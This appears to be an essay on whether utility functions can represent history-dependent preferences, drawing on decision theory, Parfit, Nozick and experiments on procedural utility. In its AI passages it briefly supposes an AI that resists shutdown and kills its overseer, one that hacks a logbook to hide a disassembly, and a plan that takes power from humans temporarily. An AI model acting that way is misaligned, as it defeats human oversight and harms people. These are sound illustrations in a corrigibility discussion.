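# Can Human Preferences Be Modelled as a Utility Function If They Depend on History?

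## Utility functions, and four meanings of "path-dependent"

A utility function represents what somebody wants by assigning a number to each possible outcome, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers assigned to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, philosophers use them to state what consistent choice requires, and AI researchers use them to represent the goals of machines and the human wishes that machines ought to serve. In many simple models, an outcome is only the final state of affairs, such as who owns what, who is alive, or how much money is in the account.

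People often care about more than that. A runner trains for a year, finishes a marathon and hangs the medal in the hall. A neighbour buys an identical medal at a flea market and hangs it in an identical hall. Most people would still much rather have won the medal than bought it. What people want also depends on what has happened to them. Before the year of training, the runner may not have wanted a medal at all. Can a utility function represent preferences like these, and if so, what does it have to assign numbers to? This matters for AI design because some proposals have a machine learn what people want and act on it, and others have it accept correction from people. Either kind of design can go wrong if its model of human preference leaves out something people care about.

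### What it means to represent a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard definition. A function *u* represents a person's preferences over a set of options if, for any two options A and B, *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A. The numbers record only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the preferences equally well. The numbers need not correspond to anything in the person's head.

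Comparing gambles requires numbers that represent how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the best outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

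Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring those distances with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then offer the person a ticket that yields Cardiff with some chance and Amsterdam otherwise. We vary the chance until the person is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so someone who starts with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff must give Bangkok 4.

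All this presumes that the person ranks lotteries by their averages. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when that is so, with four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. (The person in the holiday example relied on this in settling on 3/4.)
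- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change their order. Whoever prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam to an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. With the numbers above, that is 0.5 against 0.375.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. Each axiom can be disputed. For instance, it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as completeness requires. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

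For the medal, the most important choice is which outcomes to list, and the theorem leaves that to the modeller. If the list has a single entry, "medal in the hall", then the won medal and the bought medal get the same number, and the model can't represent the runner's preference between them. If they are separate entries, the runner can rank them like any other pair. Suppose no medal gets 0, a won medal gets 1, and the runner finds a bought medal exactly as good as a one-in-twenty chance of a won one. Then the bought medal gets 0.05, without violating any axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about ethics, that the fact that an act involved lying can count as a feature of every outcome the act leads to. It also records the worry that a modeller who may redescribe outcomes at will can make almost any apparently irrational preference fit, so that the theory rules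 out very little.

### End states, histories and control

An *end state* is the condition of the world at some time after a course of action ends. A *history*, which much of the literature calls a trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a formal treatment of agents that choose step by step, uses a "physical-state projection" to map a history *h* to the state it has reached, written here as σ(*h*). Many histories can share the same σ(*h*). An end-state utility depends only on σ(*h*), while a history utility can depend on all of *h*. Every end-state utility is therefore also a history utility, but a history utility that assigns different numbers to two histories with the same σ(*h*) is not an end-state utility.

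Some work on AI safety defines utility over histories. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines each of its utility functions as a map from histories to real numbers, even where the formula uses only part of the history. A history can be very short. In the shutdown-button model, a toy case about an AI with an off switch, it consists of an action, an observation and a second action.

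A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it could meet. In chess, a history is the record of one game, while a policy is a complete plan for answering every move an opponent might make, most of which covers positions that never arise.

Two more terms describe how an AI relates to the people in charge of it. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting it, manipulating people about it or seeking it. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, describes how such an AI treats its off switch. It does not stop people from using the switch or disable it, and it repairs the switch if it breaks, but it never presses the switch itself or talks anyone into pressing it. An AI shows *deference* when it leaves a decision to people although it could have acted on its own judgement. A household robot that asks its owner before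 every purchase defers to the owner, but it would still be incorrigible if it hid from the technician who came to change its settings. A robot that did all the shopping unasked but stopped as soon as anyone told it to would be corrigible, though it would hardly defer at all.

Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee good results. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, because a system can do harm while remaining responsive to human intervention, or do good on balance while escaping human control.

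### Four things that "path-dependent" can mean

Someone who calls human preferences path-dependent may have any of four claims in mind, and they put pressure on different parts of the theory.

**Preferences about the path.** A person has such preferences if she prefers *h* to *h*′ even though σ(*h*) = σ(*h*′). *How path dependent are human values*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of John Locke's theory of property, under which the rightful owner of a house depends on the entire chain of events by which it changed hands. Two worlds could have the same family in the house and the same name in the land register, but differ in whether an earlier owner forged the deed. Preferences may also depend on the process of choice, including who chooses, which Sen (1997) calls "process significance" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. A diner may enjoy a soup she picked but resent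 the same soup when her host picked it for her.

Strictly speaking, the medal example does not pass the test, because the runner remembers a race and the neighbour remembers a market stall, and memories are part of the end state. A defender of end-state utility can reply that the runner values the memory, the fitness or the friends' admiration, all of which outlast the race. Everyday cases nearly always leave such traces, so philosophers turn to stranger ones, such as a person who is taken apart and exactly reconstituted.

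**Preferences formed by the path.** Preferences are path-dependent in this sense if a person prefers A to B after *h* but B to A after *h*′, with the same beliefs about A and B in both cases. Before he sails, Ulysses prefers reaching home in Ithaca to life with the Sirens. He predicts that hearing them sing will reverse this preference, so he has himself tied to the mast. Neither ranking need involve any concern for how things come about, so an ordinary end-state utility function could fit either one, but no single such function could fit both.

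The condition about beliefs excludes changes in choice that come from learning, which are often mistaken for changes in preference. Someone who gives up oysters after food poisoning may want the same things as before, a pleasant meal and no illness, but now think oysters are more likely to make them ill. A fixed utility function can easily represent this, since only the probabilities have changed.

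Plans are harder to compare when the preferences themselves change. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* uses "conditional preferences", which rank plans separately for each history the agent may have reached, and notes that these alone give no easy way to compare plans across different histories. The paper therefore starts with a broader ranking that covers all the histories and derives the conditional ones from it. Ulysses faces the same problem if he knows what he wants before the song and what he would want after it, because he still can't tell from this whether it is better to become someone who has heard it.

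**Order-dependent choice.** A person's choice between two options is order-dependent if they choose A when they start with B and B when they start with A, or if they reverse their choice when the options come in a different order. Byrnes borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer who has a pineapple pizza will pay a cent to swap it for a mushroom pizza, then pay another cent to swap back. If the outcomes are pizzas, the first swap requires *u*(mushroom) > *u*(pineapple) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. After a hundred swaps, the customer has spent a dollar and has the original pizza again. Decision theorists call such a customer a money pump, and the usual argument for transitivity is that violating it exposes people to sure losses of this sort.

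But Byrnes also imagines a nastier customer, who doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. That customer makes exactly the same swaps and gets good value for the dollar. So we can't tell from the observed choices alone whether a person is violating the axioms or has a preference about the path, because we first have to decide what the outcomes are.

**Counterfactual preferences** concern what would have happened if someone had chosen otherwise or chance had gone differently. A person has such preferences if they value two cases differently, even though the same things actually happen in both, because of what would have happened instead. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) gives the example of a person who takes an exciting but risky job over a secure one and ends up unemployed. Unemployment may seem worse to that person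 because they could have had the secure job.

Their second example involves a single kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal claims. Many people would rather have the hospital toss a fair coin than hand the kidney to either patient. If the outcomes are only "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the coin toss has an expected utility of ½*u*(Ann) + ½*u*(Bob). Preferring the toss would then require this average to exceed both *u*(Ann) and *u*(Bob), which is impossible for an average of two numbers.

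Bradley and Stefánsson trace the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, to the same source. When one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random, people tend to prefer £2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay £2,500, 66 pay £2,400 and one pays nothing. They also tend to prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay £2,500 to one in which 34 pay £2,400, with the rest paying nothing in each case. Yet the second choice is the first with 66 prizes of £2,400 removed from both options, and by independence a change common to both options should make no difference. Bradley and Stefánsson explain these preferences by regret, since getting nothing is worse when one could have had £2,400 for certain than when one would probably have got nothing anyway.

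Bradley and Stefánsson argue that two assumptions are responsible for this, independence and what they call ethical actualism. Independence means that the value of what happens if the coin lands heads does not depend on what happens if it lands tails. Ethical actualism means that only the actual world matters to how good things are. Bradley and Stefánsson show that maximising expected utility requires both assumptions, and they regard neither as a demand of rationality.

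Counterfactual preferences can easily be mistaken for preferences about the path. A utility function over histories can distinguish a kidney awarded by coin toss from one awarded by decree, because the toss is an event. But suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets a kidney, it lands heads, and Ann gets the kidney as agreed. The doctor might have given it to Bob had the coin landed tails, or might have given it to Ann regardless. The events are the same in both cases, but Bob's family would care very much which was true. If the description of each state includes the doctor's private intentions, the two histories do differ, so whether a preference counts as counterfactual or as one about the path depends on how detailed that description is.

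| Meaning | Assumption under strain | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preference about the path | The choice of outcomes | One end state needs two numbers |
| Preference formed by the path | The fixity of the function | One person needs different functions at different times |
| Order-dependent choice | The axioms themselves | No numbers for the options fit the choices |
| Counterfactual preference | The restriction to what actually happens | The same events need two numbers |

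One case can involve several of these meanings. The runner wants to have won the medal, came to want it through training, and might value it less after learning that the organisers would have given one to anyone who asked.

Writers often conflate these four meanings. In the LessWrong discussion, the person who asked the question meant valuing the same state differently depending on its history. An early reply took the phrase to be about belief, and gave the example of someone who sees an apple at home, goes out, and still believes it is there. The asker answered that the apple is part of the present state. Other writers use "path-dependent" for goals that a different upbringing would have changed. Byrnes at first contrasted preferences over future states with "preferences over trajectories", but changed the second phrase to "any other kind of preference" after commenters misunderstood him.

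Confusing the meanings of "path-dependent" matters most when someone has to decide what to do about a preference. If shoppers choose a different jam because the jars are in a different order, many of them would call that a mistake and welcome help avoiding it. But the runner who would rather win a medal than buy one isn't making a mistake. An AI designer who treats the two preferences alike because both are path-dependent will build a system that either preserves the shoppers' mistake or "corrects" a runner who doesn't need correcting.

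## Thought experiments with one end state and two histories

Winning a medal and buying one leave different traces, so the runner's case can't show whether people care about the path itself. A cleaner test needs two histories with exactly the same end state. Suppose Ruth goes to bed at eleven. At three in the morning, a machine takes her body apart, atom by atom, without waking her. By four, it has put every atom where it would have been if she had slept undisturbed, and it has erased its own record of the job. At breakfast Ruth feels rested and remembers nothing, and the rest of the world is just as it would have been without the machine's work. If someone had asked her the evening before, she might well have said that she would rather sleep undisturbed.

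Stories about AI sometimes include the disassembly without the rebuilding. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes an AI that prefers whatever future states its human overseer would prefer. It might resist shutdown, kill the overseer and disassemble the brain to learn those preferences, and then bring about the future they favour. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, predicts similar behaviour from an advanced AI that is uncertain about its own utility function and treats its programmers as evidence about it. Both stories end with someone dead, so an end-state utility function can represent an objection to them by assigning low utility to worlds in which the overseer is dead. If the machine rebuilds the person exactly, that penalty no longer applies, because nobody is dead in the end state.

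The argument against end-state utility then runs as follows:

- Whether the machine comes or stays away, the world is in the same end state at breakfast.
- Ruth may reasonably prefer that the machine stay away.
- An end-state utility function gives the same number to any two histories that share an end state.
- So no end-state utility function can represent Ruth's preference.

Let *h*₀ be the quiet night and *h*₁ the night with the machine, and let σ(*h*) again be the state in which a history *h* ends. An end-state utility has the form *u*(*h*) = *v*(σ(*h*)), where *v* assigns numbers to states. Since σ(*h*₀) = σ(*h*₁), *u*(*h*₀) = *u*(*h*₁), but Ruth's preference requires *u*(*h*₀) > *u*(*h*₁).

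A small improvement in the end state is enough to break the tie the wrong way. Suppose the machine leaves a penny on the bedside table, and Ruth would rather have the penny than not. The night with the machine now has the better end state, so any end-state function that gives the penny positive value must rank that night above the quiet one. Someone who used such a function to decide on Ruth's behalf would choose the night with the machine.

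### Does the end state record the past?

In any realistic version of the story, the end states would differ. The machine would use electricity and warm the room, and a neighbour's doorbell camera might film it arriving. One commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* built a general objection on this point, using the example of a logbook in which an author writes down every event as it happens. A preference about events can then be expressed as a preference about what the logbook contains in the far future, which is a preference about an end state. The commenter granted that this requires accurate records, but argued that the real world is full of records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them in a consistent way.

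Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If an AI can hack the logbook, it will, and the entries will no longer match the events. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, he thinks it is more helpful to describe the AI as having preferences about histories, and to treat the logbook as a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

The hackable logbook seems the more serious problem. Suppose an end-state function subtracts points for any log entry that records a disassembly. A machine that takes Ruth apart and deletes the entry then scores as well as one that never touched her. The commenter may be right that nobody could alter every trace, but the machine only has to alter the traces that affect its score. In any case, Ruth's preference is about what happens to her, not about log entries. A false report that a machine had disassembled her might annoy her, but she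 would much prefer it to a true one.

The objection can also be made without the logbook. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of every particle at one time fixes its exact state at every earlier time, much as someone who knows exactly how a deck was shuffled can work backwards to the original order. However careful the machine was, the night's events would leave traces in the motion of the air and in the light that left through the window. Each complete end state *s* would therefore have only one possible history, *h*(*s*). We could then take any history utility *U* and define *v*(*s*) = *U*(*h*(*s*)), an end-state utility that ranks everything exactly as *U* does. Another commenter suggested a crude version, which gives a state 0 if it appears in a highly ranked history and −1 if it does not.

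Byrnes accepts the equivalence but considers it an irrelevant technicality. He gives the example of a preference for telling the truth right now. Translated into a preference about the world at some later date, it becomes an "unfathomably complicated" preference about the arrangement of atoms. He concludes that a suitable end-state function may well exist, but that perhaps nobody could realistically define one.

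This reply is good, but it narrows the argument. If physics is reversible, Ruth's two nights don't share an end state when we describe every particle in the world. They share one only under coarser descriptions, the kind that people and machines can observe and calculate with. The argument therefore counts against end-state utility functions that someone could write down and use. Reversible physics also does little to help a defender of end-state utility. To find the number that *v* assigns to a state, we would have to reconstruct the whole history behind it and look up *U*. And if every preference about history counts as a preference about the end state, the claim that people care only about end states is no longer informative.

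A defender might instead let the function depend on more than one moment. Byrnes counts a preference about the world in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 as purely about future states, provided that the time during the action itself plays no big role. Adding later dates doesn't help in Ruth's case, because two worlds that are the same at breakfast have the same prospects from then on. A commenter asked why the function should not cover every moment from now on. Such a function could depend on whether Ruth's atoms were lying in trays at half past three, but it would be a history utility.

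Even a history utility can fail to reflect the disassembly if its time steps are too long. The commenter who proposed the logbook noted that what counts as a state depends on how finely we divide time. A pupil planning the school day can treat each lesson as one state, but in the history lesson a single state might cover the whole Iron Age. If we recorded Ruth's world once a day, at breakfast, both histories would produce the same records.

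### Would Ruth survive?

Ruth might also have this preference because she believes that she would die at three o'clock and somebody else would wake up in her bed. Derek Parfit explored that belief in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button, and a scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A radio signal carries the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and believes that it is the traveller. In a variant, a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live, during which he can talk to his replica on Mars. It is hard to tell him that he will survive because his replica will.

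Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, intention and character, not identity. Replication preserves this continuity, so he thought that being destroyed and then replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. Otsuka (2016) thinks a replica is somebody else who merely replaces you, but he finds it reasonable to believe that you would survive if surgeons moved your whole cerebrum into your identical twin's skull and destroyed the rest of your body. A replica on Mars, by contrast, receives no part of the traveller's brain.

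Ruth's machine reuses her atoms, which makes it easier to believe that she survives. A watchmaker who takes a watch apart to clean it returns the same watch. What guides the rebuilding may also matter. *Resurrection through simulation*, an online discussion about bringing back the dead by computer, raises the question of whether a version of you with the same pattern but different causal antecedents would be the same person. Suppose Ruth's machine lost its scan and put her atoms back in the right places by luck. The woman at breakfast would be the same down to the last atom, but she would have her memories of Ruth's childhood by accident.

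If Parfit is right, Ruth has much less reason to mind, and her refusal may rest on a mistake about what she would lose. A utility function could still represent her preference, since people can consistently prefer things for bad reasons. But such a mistake would weaken the claim that her preference is reasonable, especially if she would give up the preference on reflection.

If Ruth would not survive, she has an excellent reason to refuse, but a defender of end-state utility can reply that the end states may differ, because Ruth is at the breakfast table in one and a stranger is in the other. This reply works if being Ruth is a fact about the present that her atoms don't determine, such as having Ruth's soul. Someone who believes in such souls can include them in the description of the end state. But if surviving the night means having the same brain or stream of memories continue through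 it without a break, then whether the woman at breakfast is Ruth depends on what happened between three and four, and a utility function that takes this into account depends on history.

### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose Parfit has convinced Ruth, so she no longer thinks the machine is deadly. Does she still have any reason to keep it away?

Ruth would have a reason to refuse if the machine kept her awake and in agony for the whole hour, then erased the memory. Almost anyone in her place would refuse. This variant doesn't need the disassembly. The machine could hurt her, heal her and make her forget, and nobody would doubt that the woman at breakfast was Ruth. This makes forgotten pain a better counterexample to end-state utility than disassembly, though a less striking one.

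A case from Parfit complicates this. A patient wakes in hospital without knowing whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, which he would have forgotten, or will have one hour of it later today. He hopes he had the ten hours yesterday. Similarly, Ruth might dread the machine in the evening but feel fairly calm at breakfast if someone told her it had come. If she is to use an end-state function to choose, it still has to represent her evening preference, because by breakfast she has nothing left to decide.

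Consent also changes the case. Suppose Ruth signs a form that lets the machine's owner decide by coin toss whether to take her apart, without ever telling her the result. She remembers signing in both histories, so the end states are still equal. If the procedure is painless and she agrees with Parfit, she may not care how the coin lands. Without the form, she may care a great deal whether she was taken apart, just as a patient would care if a surgeon had operated on her in her sleep without her consent, even if it left no scar. So part of what is wrong in the original story is that somebody used her body without asking. An end-state function can't count that wrong, because there is no sign of it by breakfast.

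An end-state function can easily account for risk, however. Suppose it assigns 1 to Ruth being alive at breakfast and 0 to her being dead. If the rebuilding fails one time in a thousand, the machine's visit has an expected utility of 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999. A quiet night has a utility of 1, so the function ranks it higher, but only because of the risk. As the chance of failure shrinks towards zero, so does the difference. If Ruth's reluctance disappeared with it, she would have been worried only about dying and would have no preference about the path. People who imagine the case may also find it hard to believe in a machine that never fails, so some of the unease they report may be about accidents.

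Finally, we can vary what Ruth knows. If the machine's owner announces the visit, she may spend the evening in dread, and the machine can erase that memory as well. If nobody tells her, she has no unwelcome experience at any point. Someone who thinks that only experiences can make a life go badly then has to say that nothing bad happened to her. Others would object on her behalf, even though she never finds out.

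### Nozick's machines and the history of what people own

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that more than experience matters. He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you were floating in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thought we have reasons not to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, such as brave or kind, but in his view someone who has long been floating in a tank isn't any kind of person. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Researchers have since surveyed the public about this choice. Byrnes makes a related point about an imagined rainforest campaigner,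 Sally, who would turn down a machine that made her believe she had saved the forest.

These cases refute the idea that people care only about their own experiences, but an end-state utility function can represent both refusals. After a life in the tank there is no novel, and after Sally's treatment the forest is no safer than before. A function that counts real novels and real trees will rank those end states lower.

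Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces whatever results you would have produced. Adding false memories gives us two histories with the same end state, without violence or taking a person apart. In both histories, a good novel has a woman's name on its cover, and she remembers working on it for three years. She wrote it in one history, while in the other a machine wrote it overnight and gave her the memories. If she would rather have written the book, she has a preference about the path.

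The same book applies a similar distinction to justice. Under what Nozick calls a current time-slice principle, whether a distribution of goods is just depends only on who has what now. Under a historical principle, it also depends on how people came to have it. In his own historical theory, a person is entitled to something if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or received it by gift or exchange from somebody entitled to it, and past violations of these rules should be rectified. He points out that when we decide whether a murderer in prison has a fair share, we consider what he did as well as what he has now. A reader can agree with Nozick about this example without accepting his views on property.

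Nozick uses the term "end-state principle" more broadly than decision theorists use "end-state utility". He also applies it to principles that depend on a series of distributions over time, such as one that gives someone less now because they had more before. A utility function that did this would be a history utility, but Nozick would still call it unhistorical, because it ignores whether people got their earlier shares through work, gifts or theft.

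Rectification is difficult when a history leaves no trace. Two towns could have the same houses, families and land registers, even though in one of them the present owners' grandparents stole the land and every sign of the theft has since disappeared. Under Nozick's theory, those owners owe somebody compensation, but no court could tell which town it was in. Ruth cannot tell at breakfast which history she had, either. The grandparents knew what they were doing when they took the land, though, and so does whoever sends a machine to Ruth's bedroom. A preference about the path can therefore guide people when they choose between the two histories, even if it is no use to anyone afterwards.

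*Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives a political example with the same structure. A plan that takes power away from people now and gives it back much later fits the description "humans will ultimately wind up in control" but not "humans will remain in control". People who would object to the years in between can't express that objection by ranking only end states.

### What the argument refutes

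Ruth's case, and even more clearly the case of forgotten pain, shows that usable end-state utility functions can't represent some reasonable preferences. But those preferences can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. Ruth can assign different utilities to the quiet night and the machine's visit, just as the runner could to the won medal and the bought one, and rank lotteries over them. To do so she needs a utility function over whole histories, which has its own drawbacks.

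## Evidence that people value process and history

Ruth is invented, and readers can only guess what they would want in her place. Economists and psychologists have tested real people in less strange situations, varying how a result comes about while keeping the result as nearly the same as they can.

Such experiments can show that people choose as if the path mattered, but not everything that affects a choice belongs in a model of what people want. Some choices are mistakes, like the shoppers' choice of jam. To tell whether a choice in these experiments is a mistake, we need to know whether the person would stand by it if they knew the facts, remembered correctly what had happened to them and understood the procedure. Experimenters seldom ask participants this directly, so we usually have to infer the answer from details of the design.

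### Paying to keep a decision

People often want to make a decision themselves because they expect to choose better for themselves than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, controlled for this reason in an experiment that paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated in advance the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for her to hand over the decision.

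At that threshold, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option also amounts to a lottery over sums of money. In a second part of the experiment, she saw the same lotteries with no agent or decision attached, and said what guaranteed sum each was worth to her. If she cares only about money, the two sums should be equal. But suppose, for illustration, that she values the lottery from handing over at 12 francs and the lottery from keeping control at 10. She was then giving up 2 francs to keep control. Her attitude to risk can't easily explain the gap, because it affects both valuations.

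A large majority of the principals put a positive value on the decision right itself. Some of them may have misunderstood the threshold, or set it high out of habit, as people do when they haggle. Others may have disliked depending on a stranger rather than enjoyed making the decision. The value also seems to vary with how people reach the decision. In later experiments, teams that agreed smoothly valued keeping the decision much less than individuals did, often at a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero, while teams that quarrelled over it valued it very highly.

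Even so, this is good evidence for a preference that people would endorse. A principal who likes to run her own affairs could hear the whole calculation and still think the 2 francs well spent, whereas one who had misread the instructions would want them back. As with the runner's medal, the end states are not strictly the same, because the principal remembers having decided.

Economists call the value people place on how things are decided and done *procedural utility*. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) reviewed evidence for it from across the social sciences and argued that economics should take it into account. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) distinguished between the value people get from institutions, such as the rules for sharing out money, and the value they get from doing activities they like for their own sake and being treated well by others.

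Frey and Stutzer tested for procedural utility, the value people place on how decisions are made, by studying political participation in Switzerland. Citizens and foreigners in the same canton use the same roads and schools, but only citizens can vote in its referendums. If voting rights improved people's lives only through better policies, both groups should benefit about equally. Frey and Stutzer found that stronger voting rights were associated with a larger gain in reported satisfaction among citizens than among foreigners. This is consistent with procedural utility, but citizens may also vote for policies that suit citizens, and foreigners differ from them in many other ways.

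Self-employed people report more job satisfaction than employees with the same earnings and workload. This may be because they enjoy making their own decisions, or because people who are easily pleased by work are more willing to start a business.

A fair process can also be a sign of future treatment. An employee who is refused a promotion after a careful hearing may feel better than one who gets the same refusal in a two-line email. If the hearing makes her think she has a good chance next year, an end-state utility function can represent her reaction, because only her estimate of what will happen has changed. To find out whether she values the hearing itself, we would have to remove the prospect of future treatment, for instance by asking someone who is about to retire. Much of the survey evidence on procedural utility can't separate valuing a process from valuing what it signals. Bartling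 and colleagues come closer to doing so, since their principals were playing for money in a laboratory and had no career with the agent to protect.

### A blanket and its exact copy

*How path dependent are human values* used ownership to show that an object's past can matter. Young children seem to think so too. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children a machine that seemed to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and the children were three to six years old, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Children who brought a blanket or soft toy they were strongly attached to were less willing to accept an identical replacement than those who brought a favourite toy.

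The comparison with favourite toys rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that children distrust copying machines and want their own things back. It can't rule out that children think there is a small chance the copy is wrong, which would matter more for an object they need to fall asleep.

She may also think the copy lacks something invisible. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a similar trick with a live hamster. Children aged five and six thought the duplicate had more of the hamster's physical properties than of its memories. If a child believes that her bear remembers her and the copy doesn't, the bear's present condition gives her a reason to refuse the swap. An end-state utility function could represent her choice, even though her belief is false.

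Hood and Bloom's second study is less open to this objection because it used objects without faces. Children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy, but they did not prefer the original of another kind of valuable object to its copy. The difference seems to be who once owned the object. But a child might still think the original will impress other people more, and so value it for what it will bring her later.

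It is hard to say whether children would endorse these preferences on reflection, since three-year-olds do little reflecting. Adults have similar preferences and often defend them. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy, even if she accepts a jeweller's report that nobody could tell the two apart, because she wants the ring her husband gave her.

### Leaving the experience machine

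Nozick expected people to refuse a life of pleasant illusions, and most do. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy in New Zealand (84 per cent) chose reality when given Nozick's scenario. But people may prefer reality only because they think they are already in it.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their life outside chose reality. Among those told that they would wake in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent (three students) did. Those told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly. Each group had only 24 students.

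We learn little from the prison case, because someone can value reality and still not want it if it means living in prison. The Monaco case is more puzzling, because half of the students turned down a life that was both real and rich. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to whatever life they have had so far. This is *status quo bias*, an unwarranted preference for leaving things as they are.

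But unplugging would also mean losing everyone they had known. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and also criticised the small groups and the missing details of the procedure. His own experiments suggested that the loss of relationships exaggerated the apparent bias. In a version that stressed how different real life would be, 59 per cent of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine. Smith asked a more varied group a similar question, and 71 per cent stayed. Someone who stays for friends she has loved for twenty years isn't acting only out of inertia, even if the friends turn out to be simulated.

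Weijers tried to remove the bias from the story. In his final version, students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had enjoyed that half more. Only 45 per cent recommended reality, down from 84 per cent. Taking distractions out of the story lowered the figure by about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger lowered it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the two lives lowered it by 12 more. Only the last change isolates attachment to the present state of affairs. Asking about a stranger may also remove some of that bias, but the drop could also reflect a reluctance to impose one's own taste for reality on somebody else.

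The students' reasons give more grounds for caution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer gave a reason the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although Nozick asks readers to set those aside. Training in philosophy hardly helps. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread or added to the story in these ways, compared with 39 per cent of other people. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story.

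De Brigard still defends his reading in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He adds aversion to risk as another possible cause of the refusals and points to users of the virtual world *Second Life* who find meaning there. Those users show that people can value simulated experiences, but someone can enjoy an evening in *Second Life* because they can return to their ordinary life afterwards.

These surveys are less direct evidence about history than they look, since an end-state function can already represent a refusal to plug in. Rowland (2017) came closer by asking people to compare two lives of a stranger that contained equal pleasure, only one of them in touch with reality. More than 90 per cent chose the real life, but according to the encyclopedia, Rowland didn't let them answer that the two were equally good. Anyone who thought they were, but had a slight doubt, could choose the real life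 without giving up any pleasure. We therefore don't know how much pleasure these people would give up for contact with reality, and some may not give up any.

The bias explains part of the preference for reality, probably a large part. But even after Weijers did what he could to remove the bias, almost half of his students still chose reality for the stranger, and the preference that remained may well be a value they would stand by.

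### The cold-water trials

Some experiments show quite clearly both that people care about how an experience unfolds and that they shouldn't. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students at the University of California to put one hand into painfully cold water. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial, using the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds at 14 °C and continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. After about half an hour of trials and questionnaires, each student had to choose which trial to repeat.

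Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. These students had reported their discomfort second by second on a dial. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. The order of the trials made no difference.

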